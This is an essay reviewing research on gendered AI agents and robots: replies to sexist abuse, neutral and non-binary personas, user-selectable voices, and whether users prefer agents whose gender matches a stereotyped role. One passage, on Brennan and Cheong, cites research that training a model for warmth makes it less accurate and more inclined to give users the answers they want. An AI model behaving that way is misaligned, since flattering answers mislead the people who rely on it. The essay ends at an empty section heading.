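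### Firm replies to sexist abuse

An agent can also go against a stereotype in how it behaves. A female-voiced engineering assistant that apologises whenever a user insults it breaks the stereotype of engineers while keeping to the stereotype of women. *I'd Blush if I Could*, a 2019 report for UNESCO, criticised female digital assistants for being obliging whatever the user's tone, and too tolerant of insults and sexual harassment.

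In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) tested a robot that stood up for itself. They showed 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school videos in which Sara, a robot head with a female face and voice, encourages two young people to study robotics. Sara says she would especially like to work with girls because "the future is too important to be left to men". In the version for older pupils, the young man tells her to shut up, calls her an idiot and says that girls belong in the kitchen. The milder version for younger pupils leaves out the kitchen remark.

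Each pupil saw one of three replies. In the first, Sara refused to respond, in words Apple's assistant Siri used at the time. In the second, she gave a reason. Older pupils saw her tell the heckler that gender-balanced teams make better robots. In the third, she called the heckler an idiot and said she wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

Girls' ratings of Sara's expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill all differed significantly between the replies. The reasoned reply scored highest each time and the refusal lowest. Boys' ratings did not differ. Winkle and colleagues also measured attitudes before and after the video, on a scale from 0 to 4, and found these significant changes:

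| Statement | Pupils and reply | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls find computer science and robots harder than boys do | Boys, reasoned reply | 1.66 | 1.41 | .023 |
| It is important to encourage girls to study them | Girls, counterattack | 2.57 | 2.89 | .002 |
| I am interested in learning more about robotics | Girls, counterattack | 2.42 | 2.00 | below .001 |
| I am interested in learning more about robotics | Boys, reasoned reply | 2.56 | 2.20 | below .03 |
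| I am interested in learning more about robotics | Boys, refusal | 2.68 | 2.35 | below .017 |

The counterattack shows how breaking a norm can backfire. It made girls more convinced that girls need encouragement but less interested in robotics themselves, which defeated the purpose of the video. The reasoned reply did not backfire in this way. Boys' interest fell about as much after the reasoned reply as after the refusal, so the reply itself probably did not cause the drop.

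The evidence that boys' bias dropped is weaker. Four attitudes, two genders and three replies make at least 24 before-and-after comparisons, and about one of them would be significant at the .05 level by chance alone.

In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults from universities in the United States, Japan and Sweden. The reasoned reply again made the robot more credible than the refusal did, and this time the gain did not depend on the participant's gender or country. The evidence for this difference in credibility was substantial but not overwhelming, as the data were about eight times as likely if the difference existed as if it didn't. The analysis did not settle whether the reasoned reply also beat the counterattack, although the paper's discussion says it did. Participants' gender bias did not change meaningfully.

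The adults also chose how the robot should respond to abuse. In all three countries, the most popular choice was to show empathy without apologising. In Sweden and the United States, none of the women and only about one in ten of the men wanted the robot to apologise. In Japan, about a quarter of the women and slightly more of the men did. So Mahmood and Huang's result doesn't mean that men want female agents to defer in every situation. When the user is clearly in the wrong, most people seem to prefer an agent that doesn't apologise.

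Both experiments used only a female robot, so they can't show that breaking a gender norm made her more credible. A male robot might gain just as much by giving a reason, because a relevant answer sounds more intelligent than a refusal to answer. Perugia and Lisy describe a study by Jackson and colleagues that compared male and female robots. Its male participants liked male robots that firmly rejected a request, but not female robots that did the same. Some men may therefore like a female agent less when she is firm, an effect the experiments with Sara were not designed to detect. Still, those experiments suggest that a designer can replace a female agent's evasive reply with a reasoned one and expect onlookers to find her at least as credible, whatever the cause.

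### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that users may reject a non-stereotypical agent before it can influence them. Participants in Tay and colleagues' 2013 study were less willing to use the female guard than the male one, and the women in the 2005 engineering study mostly did not choose female teachers. How much this matters depends on who chooses the agent. A university can put a female engineer in its online course, and students will meet her even if they would not have chosen her. But a company selling security robots can lose a buyer to a rival's male-voiced robot, and that buyer learns nothing from the female one. The case for casting against type is therefore strongest in education and public services. Even for a company, the loss may be bearable, since the 2013 participants did not reject the female guard outright.

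Critics can also object that such an agent is a token. Winkle and colleagues cite UNESCO's figures that women make up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of professional software developers. A company could advertise a female engineering agent as progress without raising the share of women in its own technical jobs. Users might also treat her as an exception, especially if the company's other female agents all take notes and book meetings.

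Hipólito and colleagues have a partial answer. They think designers have to consider a robot's position in relation to the people around it, as well as its appearance and personality. A robot cast as a female engineer would fail that standard if it only passed on a male expert's conclusions. Sara did better because she spoke for the university and drew attention to the shortage of women, telling viewers that they made up fewer than 30% of the people working with robots there. A visit from a real engineer might still do far more. Winkle and colleagues suggest comparing robots with human actors and other measures, and until researchers make those comparisons, an agent is easier to defend as an addition to such visits than as a substitute.

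The objection hardest to answer with data is that this approach uses female personas as instruments. Designers invent a woman, decide what she will put up with and show her to an audience to change its attitudes. In Sara's case, viewers had to watch a female character take sexist abuse. Winkle and colleagues concede that some girls may have seen the counterattack as a bad example of "men writing women", although women led the research team. They also acknowledge that giving Sara a gender went against UNESCO's advice to avoid gendered or humanlike agents.

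Their defence is that people readily see gender in robots that have hardly any gender cues. If users will hear a woman anyway, the designer can only decide how she behaves. This is persuasive for a robot with a human face and voice, but much less so for a text chatbot with a neutral name. Supporters can add that matching also uses female personas as instruments, since a company that gives a care robot a woman's voice does so to make patients more willing to accept it. The objection then applies to both sides, but it still stands. Giving the people a persona resembles some say in its design would do more to address it, and Winkle and colleagues proposed inviting pupils from their study to workshops on how they would design a feminist robot.

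## The case for neutral agents and for letting users choose

Naming a security robot John follows the stereotype that guards are men, and naming it Joan breaks that stereotype, but either name gives the robot a gender. Designers who would rather not make that decision for the user can avoid it in four ways, which are easy to confuse because people use the word "neutral" loosely.

| Proposal | What it could mean for a security robot |
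|---|---|
| No human persona | The robot has no name, face or character, and reports a stranger with an alarm and a line of text |
| Ambiguous persona | The robot has a name and a voice, but its cues are mixed, so listeners can't easily call it male or female |
| Distinctly non-binary persona | Its makers introduce it as neither male nor female, and it goes by "they" |
| Choice | The household picks the robot's voice, name and manner |

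The proposals depend on different claims. Leaving out the persona makes sense if people can do without one, and making it ambiguous makes sense if people do not assign it a gender. The argument for a non-binary persona is that agents should represent people whom designers usually leave out. Letting users choose makes sense if they are the right people to decide. Evidence for one proposal can therefore count against another. For example, if most people hear an ambiguous voice as a man's or a woman's, the ambiguity has failed, but users have more reason to want a choice.

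### Leaving out the human persona

People mostly want an agent to do its job, so a designer could leave out the character and focus on how well the agent performs. In *Why Should We Gender?* (2020), Bryant and colleagues showed 150 people a video of one robot, presented as male, female or neutral, and asked about its work in several occupations. Trust in the robot's competence did not differ significantly with its gender. Perceived competence at the occupation predicted trust better than the robot's gender or the participant's gender.

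The comparison between competence and gender shows less than it appears to, because thinking a robot competent at a job and trusting it to do that job are nearly the same opinion. The more useful finding is that the neutral robot was not trusted measurably less. However, it was still humanoid, so the experiment supports leaving out gender more than leaving out the whole persona.

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 470 Americans to find an embassy on a city map, with or without a chatbot. About a third followed written instructions, which appeared one step at a time. The others asked for directions from either a friendly or a direct version of NAVI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT. The people with written instructions found the embassy most often. Derner and colleagues suggest that this was because writing questions and reading replies took more effort than following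 the instructions.

In an older Georgia Tech experiment, published in 2003, people did a text-editing task with help from either a traditional manual or an animated talking head. All the groups did about equally well, but those with the talking head felt strongly that its help was valuable. In both experiments people managed without an agent, but both tasks were easy to explain in writing. Someone who doesn't know what to ask, or whose situation the instructions don't cover, may need a conversation.

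Designers who remove the persona should be careful not to remove the friendliness too. Among the people who used NAVI, about 76% succeeded with the friendly version and 62% with the direct one. NAVI had a robot icon and no stated gender, so its friendliness didn't depend on a human character, and a plain text assistant can also encourage its users without having a woman's name.

Gender-neutral design works best for agents that communicate in text, because listeners may hear a robot's voice as male or female whatever its makers intended.

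### Ambiguous voices and faces

*The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) describes Project Q, in which Copenhagen Pride and several partners tried to make a genderless voice. Men's voices typically have a pitch between 85 and 180 hertz and women's between 140 and 255, so the designers gave Q a pitch where the two ranges overlap. About 4,600 non-binary people in Denmark, the United Kingdom and Venezuela judged the voice. Roughly half couldn't tell its gender, and the other half heard a man or a woman.

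An ambiguous voice can therefore leave an agent's gender open for many people, but not for everyone. Reina and colleagues also cite an experiment by Torre and colleagues (2023) in which such a voice made people less likely to assign a gender to a robot, even when the robot had stereotypically gendered attributes. This is the best argument for ambiguity, because it suggests that the voice can weaken cues from the rest of the persona. One drawback is that these voices can sound unclear or unnatural.

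Gulz, Haake and Tärning (2007), in *Visual Gender and Its Motivational and Cognitive Effects*, ran into a different problem with faces while trying to improve on Baylor's engineering agents. They suspected that the young, feminine agents had raised women's confidence partly through prejudice. A student might think such an engineer less competent than a typical male one and conclude that if she could do it, anyone could. An androgynous presenter might recruit students without relying on that prejudice.

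In one study, four animated presenters used the same script and gestures. Each of 158 Swedish students, aged 17 to 19, watched one of them describe a university course in computer engineering for about two minutes and reported how the presentation had affected their attitude to the course. The students then saw all four presenters and ranked them.

| Presenter | Ranked first | Ranked last | Net attitude score, male students | Net attitude score, female students |
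|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine woman | 40 | 52 | +46 | +31 |
| More androgynous woman | 48 | 25 | +27 | +32 |
| More androgynous man | 47 | 24 | +7 | +21 |
| Masculine man | 23 | 57 | +58 | +31 |

The attitude scores add two points for every student who reported a positive influence and three for a very positive one, and subtract the same for negative influences. (The net figures here come from the study's separate positive and negative totals.)

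The students preferred the two androgynous presenters, and 46 of them ranked both in the top two, compared with about 26 expected by chance. But male students' attitudes improved most with the masculine man, whom the students as a group liked least. Female students' attitudes improved about equally with three presenters and less with the androgynous man. As in Baylor and Plant's study, the agents that students said they preferred were not reliably the ones that influenced them.

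However, the attitude scores are less reliable than the rankings because the rankings use everyone's answers. The attitude scores exclude the 90 students who reported only a slight influence, so they depend on about 17 students per presenter, and a few enthusiastic young men could have produced much of the gap.

The presenters were also less androgynous than the labels suggest. Half of the eight teenagers who tested an early version of the androgynous woman were at first unsure of her gender, and they found her rather unattractive. Gulz and colleagues then changed her hair, colouring and lighting. In the main experiment, students readily described her as a woman and her counterpart as a "guy". Ten chose her because she was a woman, and nobody cited her gender as a reason for ranking her last, whereas ten cited gender as a reason against the more feminine woman. The experiment is therefore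 good evidence for giving a female engineer less stereotyped looks, but weak evidence for using a face whose gender people can't identify, because the researchers had to abandon the version that came closest.

Reina and colleagues tested faces with fewer cues. They said they were developing a virtual assistant and showed nine computer-generated faces (three masculine, three feminine and three neutral) to 359 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. Whether a face was masculine, feminine or neutral made no significant difference to how assertive, warm, likeable or attractive people found it, or to how willing they were to interact with it.

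These results suggest that a neutral face has no drawback for designers, but no benefit either, since even the gendered faces didn't trigger the usual stereotypes. The faces had no hair, clothes or body, and Reina and colleagues think the cues may have been too faint. Grassini and Guidi used much stronger cues, and their robots' looks did affect how suitable they seemed for masculine tasks. People in their pre-test rated the masculine robot 6.7 out of 7 for masculinity and the feminine one 6.3 for femininity. Grassini and Guidi also named particular jobs, while Reina and colleagues asked only about an assistant in general, so participants in the Reina study had no role stereotype to match the faces against.

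The stereotypes may also have weakened. iVizLab's *AI Ethics*, which summarizes research with male, female and androgynous characters, reports that people's views of traits and roles were mostly as balanced as those in recent research on humans.

### Distinctly non-binary agents

A third of Reina and colleagues' participants were non-binary, which is rare in this field. These non-binary participants rated the faces lower than men and women did, whatever the face's gender, although the researchers had expected them to like the neutral faces best. Their average likeability rating was 2.73 on a five-point scale, while men and women each averaged about 3.4.

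Attitudes to gender may partly explain this. Non-binary participants scored lower on questionnaires about prejudice towards women and men, and the difference in likeability was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for those scores. Reina and colleagues suggest that non-binary participants may have objected to seeing gender presented as a line from masculine to feminine, with "neutral" as the midpoint. Many non-binary people also express their gender by combining masculine and feminine features, so a face with few of either doesn't resemble them.

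Reina and colleagues conclude that designers should offer more gender-diverse faces instead of looking for a neutral one. Their experiment gives a reason to doubt the neutral faces, but it didn't compare them with gender-diverse ones.

More direct evidence comes from Danielescu and colleagues (2023), who designed a synthetic voice called Sam with the help of non-binary and transgender people. Non-binary listeners were significantly more likely than cisgender listeners (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth) to prefer a non-binary voice, and they especially liked a balance of masculine and feminine features. Other listeners may at first find such voices strange or unintelligent. In interviews by Stolp-Smith and Williams (2024), transgender and non-binary users also stressed pronouns and inclusive language, so the voice is only part of the design.

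The best argument for an agent like Sam is representation, since men and women can easily find agents that sound like them and non-binary people usually can't. Q doesn't solve this problem, because someone who hears Q as a man hasn't met a non-binary character. A stated identity also leaves users less room to assign the agent a gender themselves, though some probably still will.

However, a company can't avoid role stereotypes this way. If its only non-binary agent is an assistant, it associates non-binary people with the same subordinate job that critics object to giving women. Making Sam the default for everyone would also please some listeners but put off others. A non-binary persona is easier to defend as one of several options for users, or as one of several characters in the same product.

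### Whether neutrality lasts

Users may assign a gender to an agent even when its designer leaves gender out. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, tested this in October 2026 with 1,060 American adults, who each had five three-minute text conversations with a chatbot they knew was an AI. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The researchers instructed it to come across as anything from very masculine (0) to very feminine (6), and participants then rated it on the same scale.

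When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the scale's midpoint of 3. Women rated these chatbots a little more masculine than men did (p = .047).

A lean of 0.27 on a seven-point scale is small. The experiment may also have exaggerated how readily people assign a gender, because participants were asked for one after every conversation. On the other hand, an average close to the midpoint doesn't prove that most people had no gender in mind, because if some heard a man and others a woman, their ratings would partly cancel out. Fadaei and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a baseline for ordinary chatbots, since their models were explicitly instructed to seem neutral.

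Participants' comments on their ratings are more of a problem for neutrality. Many judged the chatbot's gender by what it talked about. One person rated a chatbot with the "very feminine" instruction as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of male relatives. Participants also rated models instructed to seem masculine as more masculine in conversations about sport than in ones about relationships. Other participants resisted the stereotype. One chose the midpoint because men and women can both enjoy basketball.

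ChatGPT has no face and a gender-neutral name, but Wong and Kim (2023), cited by Fadaei and colleagues, similarly found that people see it as male more often than female, and that the abilities and social roles it presents affect this perception. Han and colleagues (2025) found, with both direct questions and indirect measures, the same male default for neutral chatbots, although an occupation could change it. Experience may not remove this tendency, since Steeds and colleagues (2026) report that implicit stereotyping of ChatGPT persists over time.

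If users infer an agent's gender partly from its job, a neutral agent could still end up matching the stereotype. Users might hear a neutral coding assistant as a man because it writes code, and a neutral counsellor as a woman, or at least as less masculine, because it offers comfort. The company could still truthfully say it had not chosen the stereotypical pairing. Seaborn and Pennefather, whom Reina and colleagues cite, argue that agents described as neutral often take on masculine norms in this way.

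Supporters of neutrality can reply that a vague impression of gender matters less than a gendered voice. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as slightly masculine gets a much weaker message about men and computers than someone who hears a male voice explain code every day. Users also assign different genders to a neutral agent, so they don't all see the same pairing of gender and role. This reply is reasonable, but it defends the weaker claim that neutrality reduces gendering without preventing it. Researchers could test the reply by asking users which gender they had assigned to a neutral agent and checking whether those who had assigned the stereotypical gender rated the agent higher.

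### Letting users choose

If users will assign an agent a gender anyway, designers might as well let them choose it openly. Ayanna Howard, who worked with Bryant on the 2020 study, told the radio programme Science Friday that designers should not add gender to robots. She said that giving a surgical robot a male persona, for example, reinforces the assumption that surgeons are men. She thought people should be able to choose, and expected them to assign genders in any case.

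Choice may also make people like an agent more. In a Georgia Tech experiment published in 2007, researchers varied whether people could customise a talking head and how suitable it seemed for the task. The "illusion of customization" significantly improved people's overall impressions of the agent, while the agent's apparent suitability had little or no effect. In an earlier experiment there, people did better at an editing task when they could choose between a talking head and ordinary online help.

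These findings weaken one argument for matching. If feeling that they chose an agent improves users' impressions of it more than its suitability does, a company might gain more from offering several personas than from finding the one that best fits the job. However, the experiments didn't compare choice with gender matching, so this is only a plausible extension of the findings.

The word "illusion" should also worry anyone who defends choice as a matter of respect for users. If a feeling of control is enough, a company can offer options that change very little and still get the benefit. The 2007 experiment also found that agents motivated and persuaded people more when people had chosen them. This is useful in a tutor, but it gives customers a reason to be careful with an assistant that sells insurance.

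Using gender to guess what users want is a bad idea, as Derner and colleagues' results show. Women's odds of finding the embassy were about 2.9 times as high with the friendly version of NAVI as with the direct one, and the difference for men was not significant. But the test of whether style affected women and men differently was not significant either (p = .14), and men's estimated odds were also higher with the friendly version, by about a third. On these figures, giving women the friendly version and men the direct one would have reinforced a stereotype and probably given men the worse assistant.

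Derner and colleagues recommend that designers let users control the style and make the options clear. Their participants could not choose a version, so the experiment supports the warning more than the recommendation. In the same experiment, people who used chatbots more often were more satisfied with NAVI but less likely to find the embassy, so users who pick the agent they enjoy most may not get the best help.

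### When the only choice is a voice

In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) object to the common option of switching between a male and a female voice. They describe an AI agent that helps run live and online events. Its designers had given it a male persona and voice, and a faculty member asked whether they could offer a female voice too.

Brennan and Cheong point out that the two agents would behave identically, so users could only choose between them by which gender they preferred to hear in that role. The switch might therefore become "a referendum on gender". An organiser who picked the male voice would have expressed a view about who should run a meeting, even without meaning to.

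Brennan and Cheong proposed a second agent with its own personality, so that people would have some other reason to choose it. They warned that making the female agent warmer and more deferential would build the stereotype into its behaviour. It might also make the agent less reliable because, according to research they cite, training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more likely to give users the answers they want. Designers would need to test both agents before release to check whether they differed only as intended.

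The objection is strongest when one person chooses for many, as an event organiser does. It is weaker for a phone or a home speaker, where someone with poor hearing may pick whichever voice is easier to follow and nobody else has to listen to it. Refusing the switch doesn't avoid the problem either, because everyone then gets the male voice, which Brennan and Cheong acknowledge was itself a gendered choice.

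The switch makes users choose by gender because its options differ in nothing else. A list of six voices that vary in pitch, accent and pace would give people other grounds for choosing, and so would controls for manner. Gulz and colleagues suggested having several characters take turns as presenter instead. Users would then meet a range of characters without having to rank them.

### Choices in current products

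By late 2026 users could often adjust an assistant's manner as well as its voice. Brennan and Cheong describe preset styles in ChatGPT, written backstories in the companion app Kindroid, free-text definitions in Character.AI (a service for talking to invented characters), and products with sliders for personality traits. With written descriptions, people can create almost any combination of gender and role, such as a gentle male nurse or a blunt female mechanic, and they can create stereotypical agents equally well.

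Text chatbots may not need a special setting. Fadaei and colleagues used a short instruction, without examples, to change how masculine or feminine three current models seemed. The models seemed less extreme than instructed, and neighbouring levels were sometimes hard to tell apart, so this control is rough. The researchers put the instruction in the part of the prompt that a developer writes, but a user's request would probably have a similar effect.

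Options make little difference if people never look for them, because they then keep the company's default. In 2021, Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in American English and began asking people to pick a voice when they set up a device. Asking at set-up makes more people choose, but they can still choose the stereotype.

Letting users choose is harder when many people share an agent. A hospital's reception robot serves hundreds of people a day and has to greet each of them before it can ask which voice they prefer. Patients could change the voice afterwards, but the hospital would still have to choose one for the greeting.

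## How strong and how general the preference is

Matching an agent to its job makes sense only if users reliably prefer the match, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they do. Perugia and Lisy reviewed research on humanoid robots up to 2021, covering 35 papers and 3,902 participants. They concluded that giving a robot a gender leads people to stereotype it but does not change how much they like or accept it, which makes gender "more harmful than useful" as a design feature.

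This sounds like a refutation of the case for matching, but it is a weaker result than that, because of what the review counted.

### What the review counted

In May 2021, Perugia and Lisy searched five databases for phrases such as "female robot" and found 553 papers. They kept only experiments that gave the same humanoid robot at least two genders. This makes the evidence cleaner, because people comparing different robots may be reacting to their bodies rather than their genders. They then listed every outcome these experiments measured and counted how many differed significantly between the male and female versions.

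Of 132 outcomes, 22 (17%) differed significantly between male and female robots. Chance alone would produce about seven, so a robot's gender probably has some effect. But none of the 15 measures of likability, ten of competence or eight of acceptance differed. Most of the significant differences matched stereotypes. People saw female robots as warmer and male robots as more assertive, and thought each better suited to tasks associated with its gender.

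The clearest of these effects came from studies that used pictures. Only three of the 35 papers relied on still images: Eyssel and Hegel's study of two robot heads, and two by Bernotat and colleagues, who redrew a robot's waist and shoulders to make it look male or female. Bernotat's studies replicated Eyssel and Hegel's, so the three papers amount to one finding that held up, not three. Someone who sees only a picture has little except gender to judge by. Rea and colleagues had 39 people chat with a physical robot called Taylor, which the researchers referred to as "he" or "she". They found little or no stereotyping, but with so few people they could easily have missed a modest effect.

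The review's main limit is that its count of 22 covers only overall differences between male and female robots, and a match effect can cancel out in that comparison. If people prefer female carers by one point and male guards by one point, neither gender is ahead on average. Most of the 35 papers couldn't have found a match effect anyway, because their robots had only one job, such as telling a story or asking for donations.

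Perugia and Lisy also found 32 outcomes where the effect of the robot's gender depended on another factor. For half of them, that factor was the participant's gender. Their summary of the other half lists five papers, including Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel's experiment, in which a female robot did better on a masculine task. The summary leaves out the match effect that Tay and colleagues reported in 2014, although the review covers that experiment. The review is therefore good evidence that people don't generally like robots of one gender more, but much weaker evidence about whether they like robots that fit their jobs.

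An earlier review gave more weight to stereotypes. In *Gender and Robots*, Widder (2022) read 46 studies published up to 2018 and concluded that robots "absorb human gender stereotypes". Widder found the studies through Google Scholar rather than a systematic search, and warned that many left out effect sizes or reported non-significant results. Neither review combined effect sizes, so designers can't use either to estimate how much a match matters.

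### Robots on masculine and feminine tasks

The more useful experiments gave male and female robots both kinds of task. In *Keep an Eye on the Task!*, Kuchenbrandt, Häring and colleagues (2014) kept the work almost identical. Seventy-three Germans, mostly students, sorted objects into a box on a touch-screen table while a small humanoid robot told them what to pick up and where to put it. Half sorted tools and the other half sorted sewing equipment. The robot was either Nero, with a male voice, or Nera, with a female voice.

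The robot's gender made no significant difference to how competent it seemed or how willing people were to accept its help again, whichever box they were sorting. The task did affect willingness to accept help, which averaged 5.09 on a seven-point scale after the toolbox and 3.69 after the sewing box. People also saw the robot as more humanlike when it helped with tools, and they made fewer errors (about 1.8 in 15 trials, against 3 with sewing equipment). Some of these errors came from following the robot's instructions, three of which were deliberately wrong.

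Nera's users did no better with the sewing box than Nero's, so if the sewing box clashed with anything, it was with the robot itself rather than its gender. Later researchers have sometimes described this result imprecisely. Neuteboom and de Graaf, for example, cite it as evidence that people perform worse when a task violates their ideas of what fits a gender.

Neuteboom and de Graaf's own experiment with the hospital robots Alexander and Alexandra had a similar outcome. It found no significant match effect, but participants trusted the robot's capacity more when it analysed data than when it gave emotional support, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread around the average). However, the emotional-support job, which was the feminine one, may not have seemed very feminine. In the pretest, people rated it 6.67 out of 9 for being social and 6.78 for being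 analytical, probably because the description said the robot worked from large datasets.

Both experiments suggest that people doubt whether robots belong in feminine jobs. *Gender role stereotypes at work in humanoid robots* (Parlangeli, Palmitesta and colleagues, 2022) found the same doubt alongside a match effect. The study used pictures of eight existing robots, four masculine and four feminine. Each of the 240 Italian participants saw one masculine and one feminine robot and rated how well each suited eight roles, including bodyguard, driver, teacher and staying at home with a sick child. Participants also rated how far each role belonged to a man or a woman, on a five-point scale.

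For each step towards "always a woman" on that scale, a masculine robot's fitness fell by 0.36 points and a feminine robot's rose by 0.17. The pattern was statistically clear but small in practice, because participants on average rated the feminine roles only about half a step more feminine than the masculine ones. That difference shifts fitness by roughly 0.2 points for masculine robots and 0.1 for feminine ones.

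Masculine robots fitted masculine roles better regardless of how humanlike they were, but feminine robots fitted feminine roles better only if they were very humanlike. The result for feminine robots depends heavily on one android, Nadine, which scored 96 out of 100 for human likeness. The other three feminine robots scored between 31 and 49.

Forgas-Coll and Huertas-Garcia tested a different kind of match, between a service robot's gender and its personality. According to Perugia and Lisy, the stereotypical combinations (a cooperative female and a competitive male) did no better than the reversed ones at making people want to use the robot. The cooperative female did better than the competitive male, but matching can't explain that difference because both fit a stereotype. Customers may want service staff to be cooperative, or they may prefer female robots in service jobs, as participants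 did in a 2022 study by Seo.

### What happens when people know the robot's abilities

People may rely on gender only when they have no better information. Dufour and Ehrwein Nihan tested this in *Do Robots Need to Be Stereotyped?* (2016) with 121 visitors to an open day at a Swiss engineering school. Each visitor saw a picture of a robot called Christian or Christine and rated, from 1 to 7, how far it could be used for heavy car repairs, such as changing a motor, and for light ones, such as changing spark plugs. Some visitors read that the robot could lift 15 kilograms, some read that it could lift 150, and the rest read nothing about its strength.

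| Stated strength | Work | Christine | Christian | Christian's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | Heavy | 3.29 | 4.44 | 1.15 |
| None given | Light | 2.82 | 5.06 | 2.24 |
| 15 kg (too weak) | Heavy | 3.12 | 4.50 | 1.38 |
| 15 kg (strong enough) | Light | 4.77 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| 150 kg (strong enough) | Heavy | 4.60 | 4.63 | 0.03 |
| 150 kg (strong enough) | Light | 4.68 | 4.32 | −0.36 |

Christian had a large lead when visitors knew nothing about the robots' strength, and almost none when they read that the robot was strong enough for the job. The information mainly helped Christine, whose rating for light work rose by nearly two points at either stated strength. Christian's rating for light work barely changed at 15 kilograms and fell by about 0.7 points at 150. For heavy work he scored about the same at both strengths, so visitors seem to have judged the male robot leniently even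 when they read that it was too weak for the job.

This is encouraging for designers who want a female mechanic, because a line of technical description is easy to add. But with about 20 people per version, the experiment can't show that the gap disappears. For heavy work with robots that could lift 150 kilograms, the data are compatible with either robot leading by about a point. The most direct test of the idea compared heavy and light work for the robots that could lift 15 kilograms, and the result was not significant (p = .08). Dufour and Ehrwein Nihan also tested only masculine work. They suggest a similar experiment with a caring job, in which participants would learn how well the robot responds to feelings. A claim that a robot is empathetic might not reassure anyone, though, because it is harder to state and believe than a claim about lifting strength.

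### A penalty for feminine agents

*Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility...* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026) provides recent evidence of a match effect outside robotics. People rated the credibility (competence, trustworthiness and goodwill) of AI assistants that appeared male or female and did a stereotypically masculine or feminine task.

Participants did not prefer female assistants overall. Assistants perceived as very feminine were the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. The credibility of assistants perceived as masculine didn't depend on the task.

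The role again affected ratings of the female agent more than the male agent in the chatbot experiment by Baxter and colleagues, which McDonnell and Baxter (2019) followed with a journal article, *Chatbots and Gender Stereotyping*. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with the male bot was 0.18 points higher in car mechanics than in banking, while satisfaction with the female bot was 0.46 points lower. The female bot accounts for nearly three-quarters of the combined change. Christine's ratings also changed much more than Christian's in the Swiss experiment, and Manzi's review found a similar imbalance for human workers.

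One possible reason is that people tend to see ungendered agents as male, which Widder found for robots too. A male voice would then add little to what users already assumed, while a very feminine one would stand out and bring the stereotype of women to mind. Videira and DeAndrea's experiment doesn't show whether this is the explanation.

A one-sided effect, in which male agents do equally well in any role, contradicts the general claim that agents do better in roles that fit them. Matching may still help designers, because its benefit depends on how the two agents compare within each task, as these invented ratings illustrate.

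| Invented case | Female agent, feminine task | Male agent, feminine task | Female agent, masculine task | Male agent, masculine task | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female agents gain and lose | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 |
| Female agents only lose | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0 − (−1.0) = 1.0 |

The match effect is 1.0 in both cases, and male agents score 5.0 throughout. In the upper case, a company gains half a point each by making its carer female and its guard male. In the lower case, it gains a full point by making the guard male and nothing by making the carer female. Videira and DeAndrea's result resembles the upper case, because very feminine assistants scored highest on feminine tasks. Baxter and colleagues had no feminine task, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two cases.

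In both cases, a company that followed users' ratings could give a male agent any job with little or no loss of approval, but would have to keep its female agents out of masculine work. Anyone who thinks agents shape beliefs about real people should find this more worrying than a symmetrical preference, because it would limit only female agents.

The penalty was strongest for assistants that seemed very feminine, so designers might keep it small by giving a female technical assistant a less stereotyped voice or appearance. In a study by Gulz and colleagues, students liked the more androgynous woman as a presenter of an engineering course, which gives this idea some support.

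Participants in Baxter and colleagues' experiment were most satisfied with the non-gendered mechanic bot. "MyMechanic Bot" scored 4.22 for satisfaction, compared with 3.70 for "Mechanic Mark", who fitted the stereotype, and 3.21 for "Mechanic Marie". The gap between the non-gendered and male bots was slightly larger than the gap between the male and female bots.

### Evidence against a general penalty

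In Parlangeli and colleagues' study, judgments of masculine robots depended more on the role than judgments of feminine ones did, which doesn't fit a penalty that falls only on feminine agents. Participants in that study looked at pictures of robots and judged their fitness for a role, whereas Videira and DeAndrea asked about the credibility of conversational assistants. A person may think a masculine robot unfit to stay with a sick child and still believe what a masculine chatbot says about childcare.

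The largest experiments here concern management, a job that people associate with men. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), Cui and Yasseri found that people judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones after an unfavourable decision. Han, Cui and Yasseri then ran two preregistered experiments with 2,505 people for *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026). Participants worked together online to identify a robber in a visual puzzle, and an AI manager gave one of them a 50p bonus as best player, though the choice was actually random.

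In one experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of a manager, who was called "she", "he" or just "the manager" and was portrayed either as a confident problem-solver or as someone who struggled and gave in easily. Gender had no significant effect on any of six ratings, including competence, trust and leadership, whether or not the decision had gone the participant's way. The sample was large enough to reliably detect differences of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, so a sizeable penalty for female managers is unlikely in this setting. The description of the manager's competence did affect ratings, especially among participants who had not won.

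In the other experiment, 1,348 people saw a face instead of a description. Those who perceived the face as feminine rated the manager as more competent and trustworthy than those who perceived it as masculine, the reverse of what role congruity theory predicts for a masculine job. The difference was small. Perceived gender explained 0.9% of the variation in competence ratings that other factors left unexplained, while winning or losing the bonus explained 5.9%. Perceived gender had no significant overall effect on leadership ratings or willingness to work with the manager.

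Han, Cui and Yasseri conclude that faces bring out gender bias that text does not. They may be right, but the face experiment also dropped the written description of the manager's ability, so participants may have relied on the face because they had less to read. Neither experiment included a feminine job, so the advantage for feminine faces could come from a general liking for them. Even so, the two experiments make it hard to argue that female agents always lose credibility in masculine roles.

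### Why small experiments disagree

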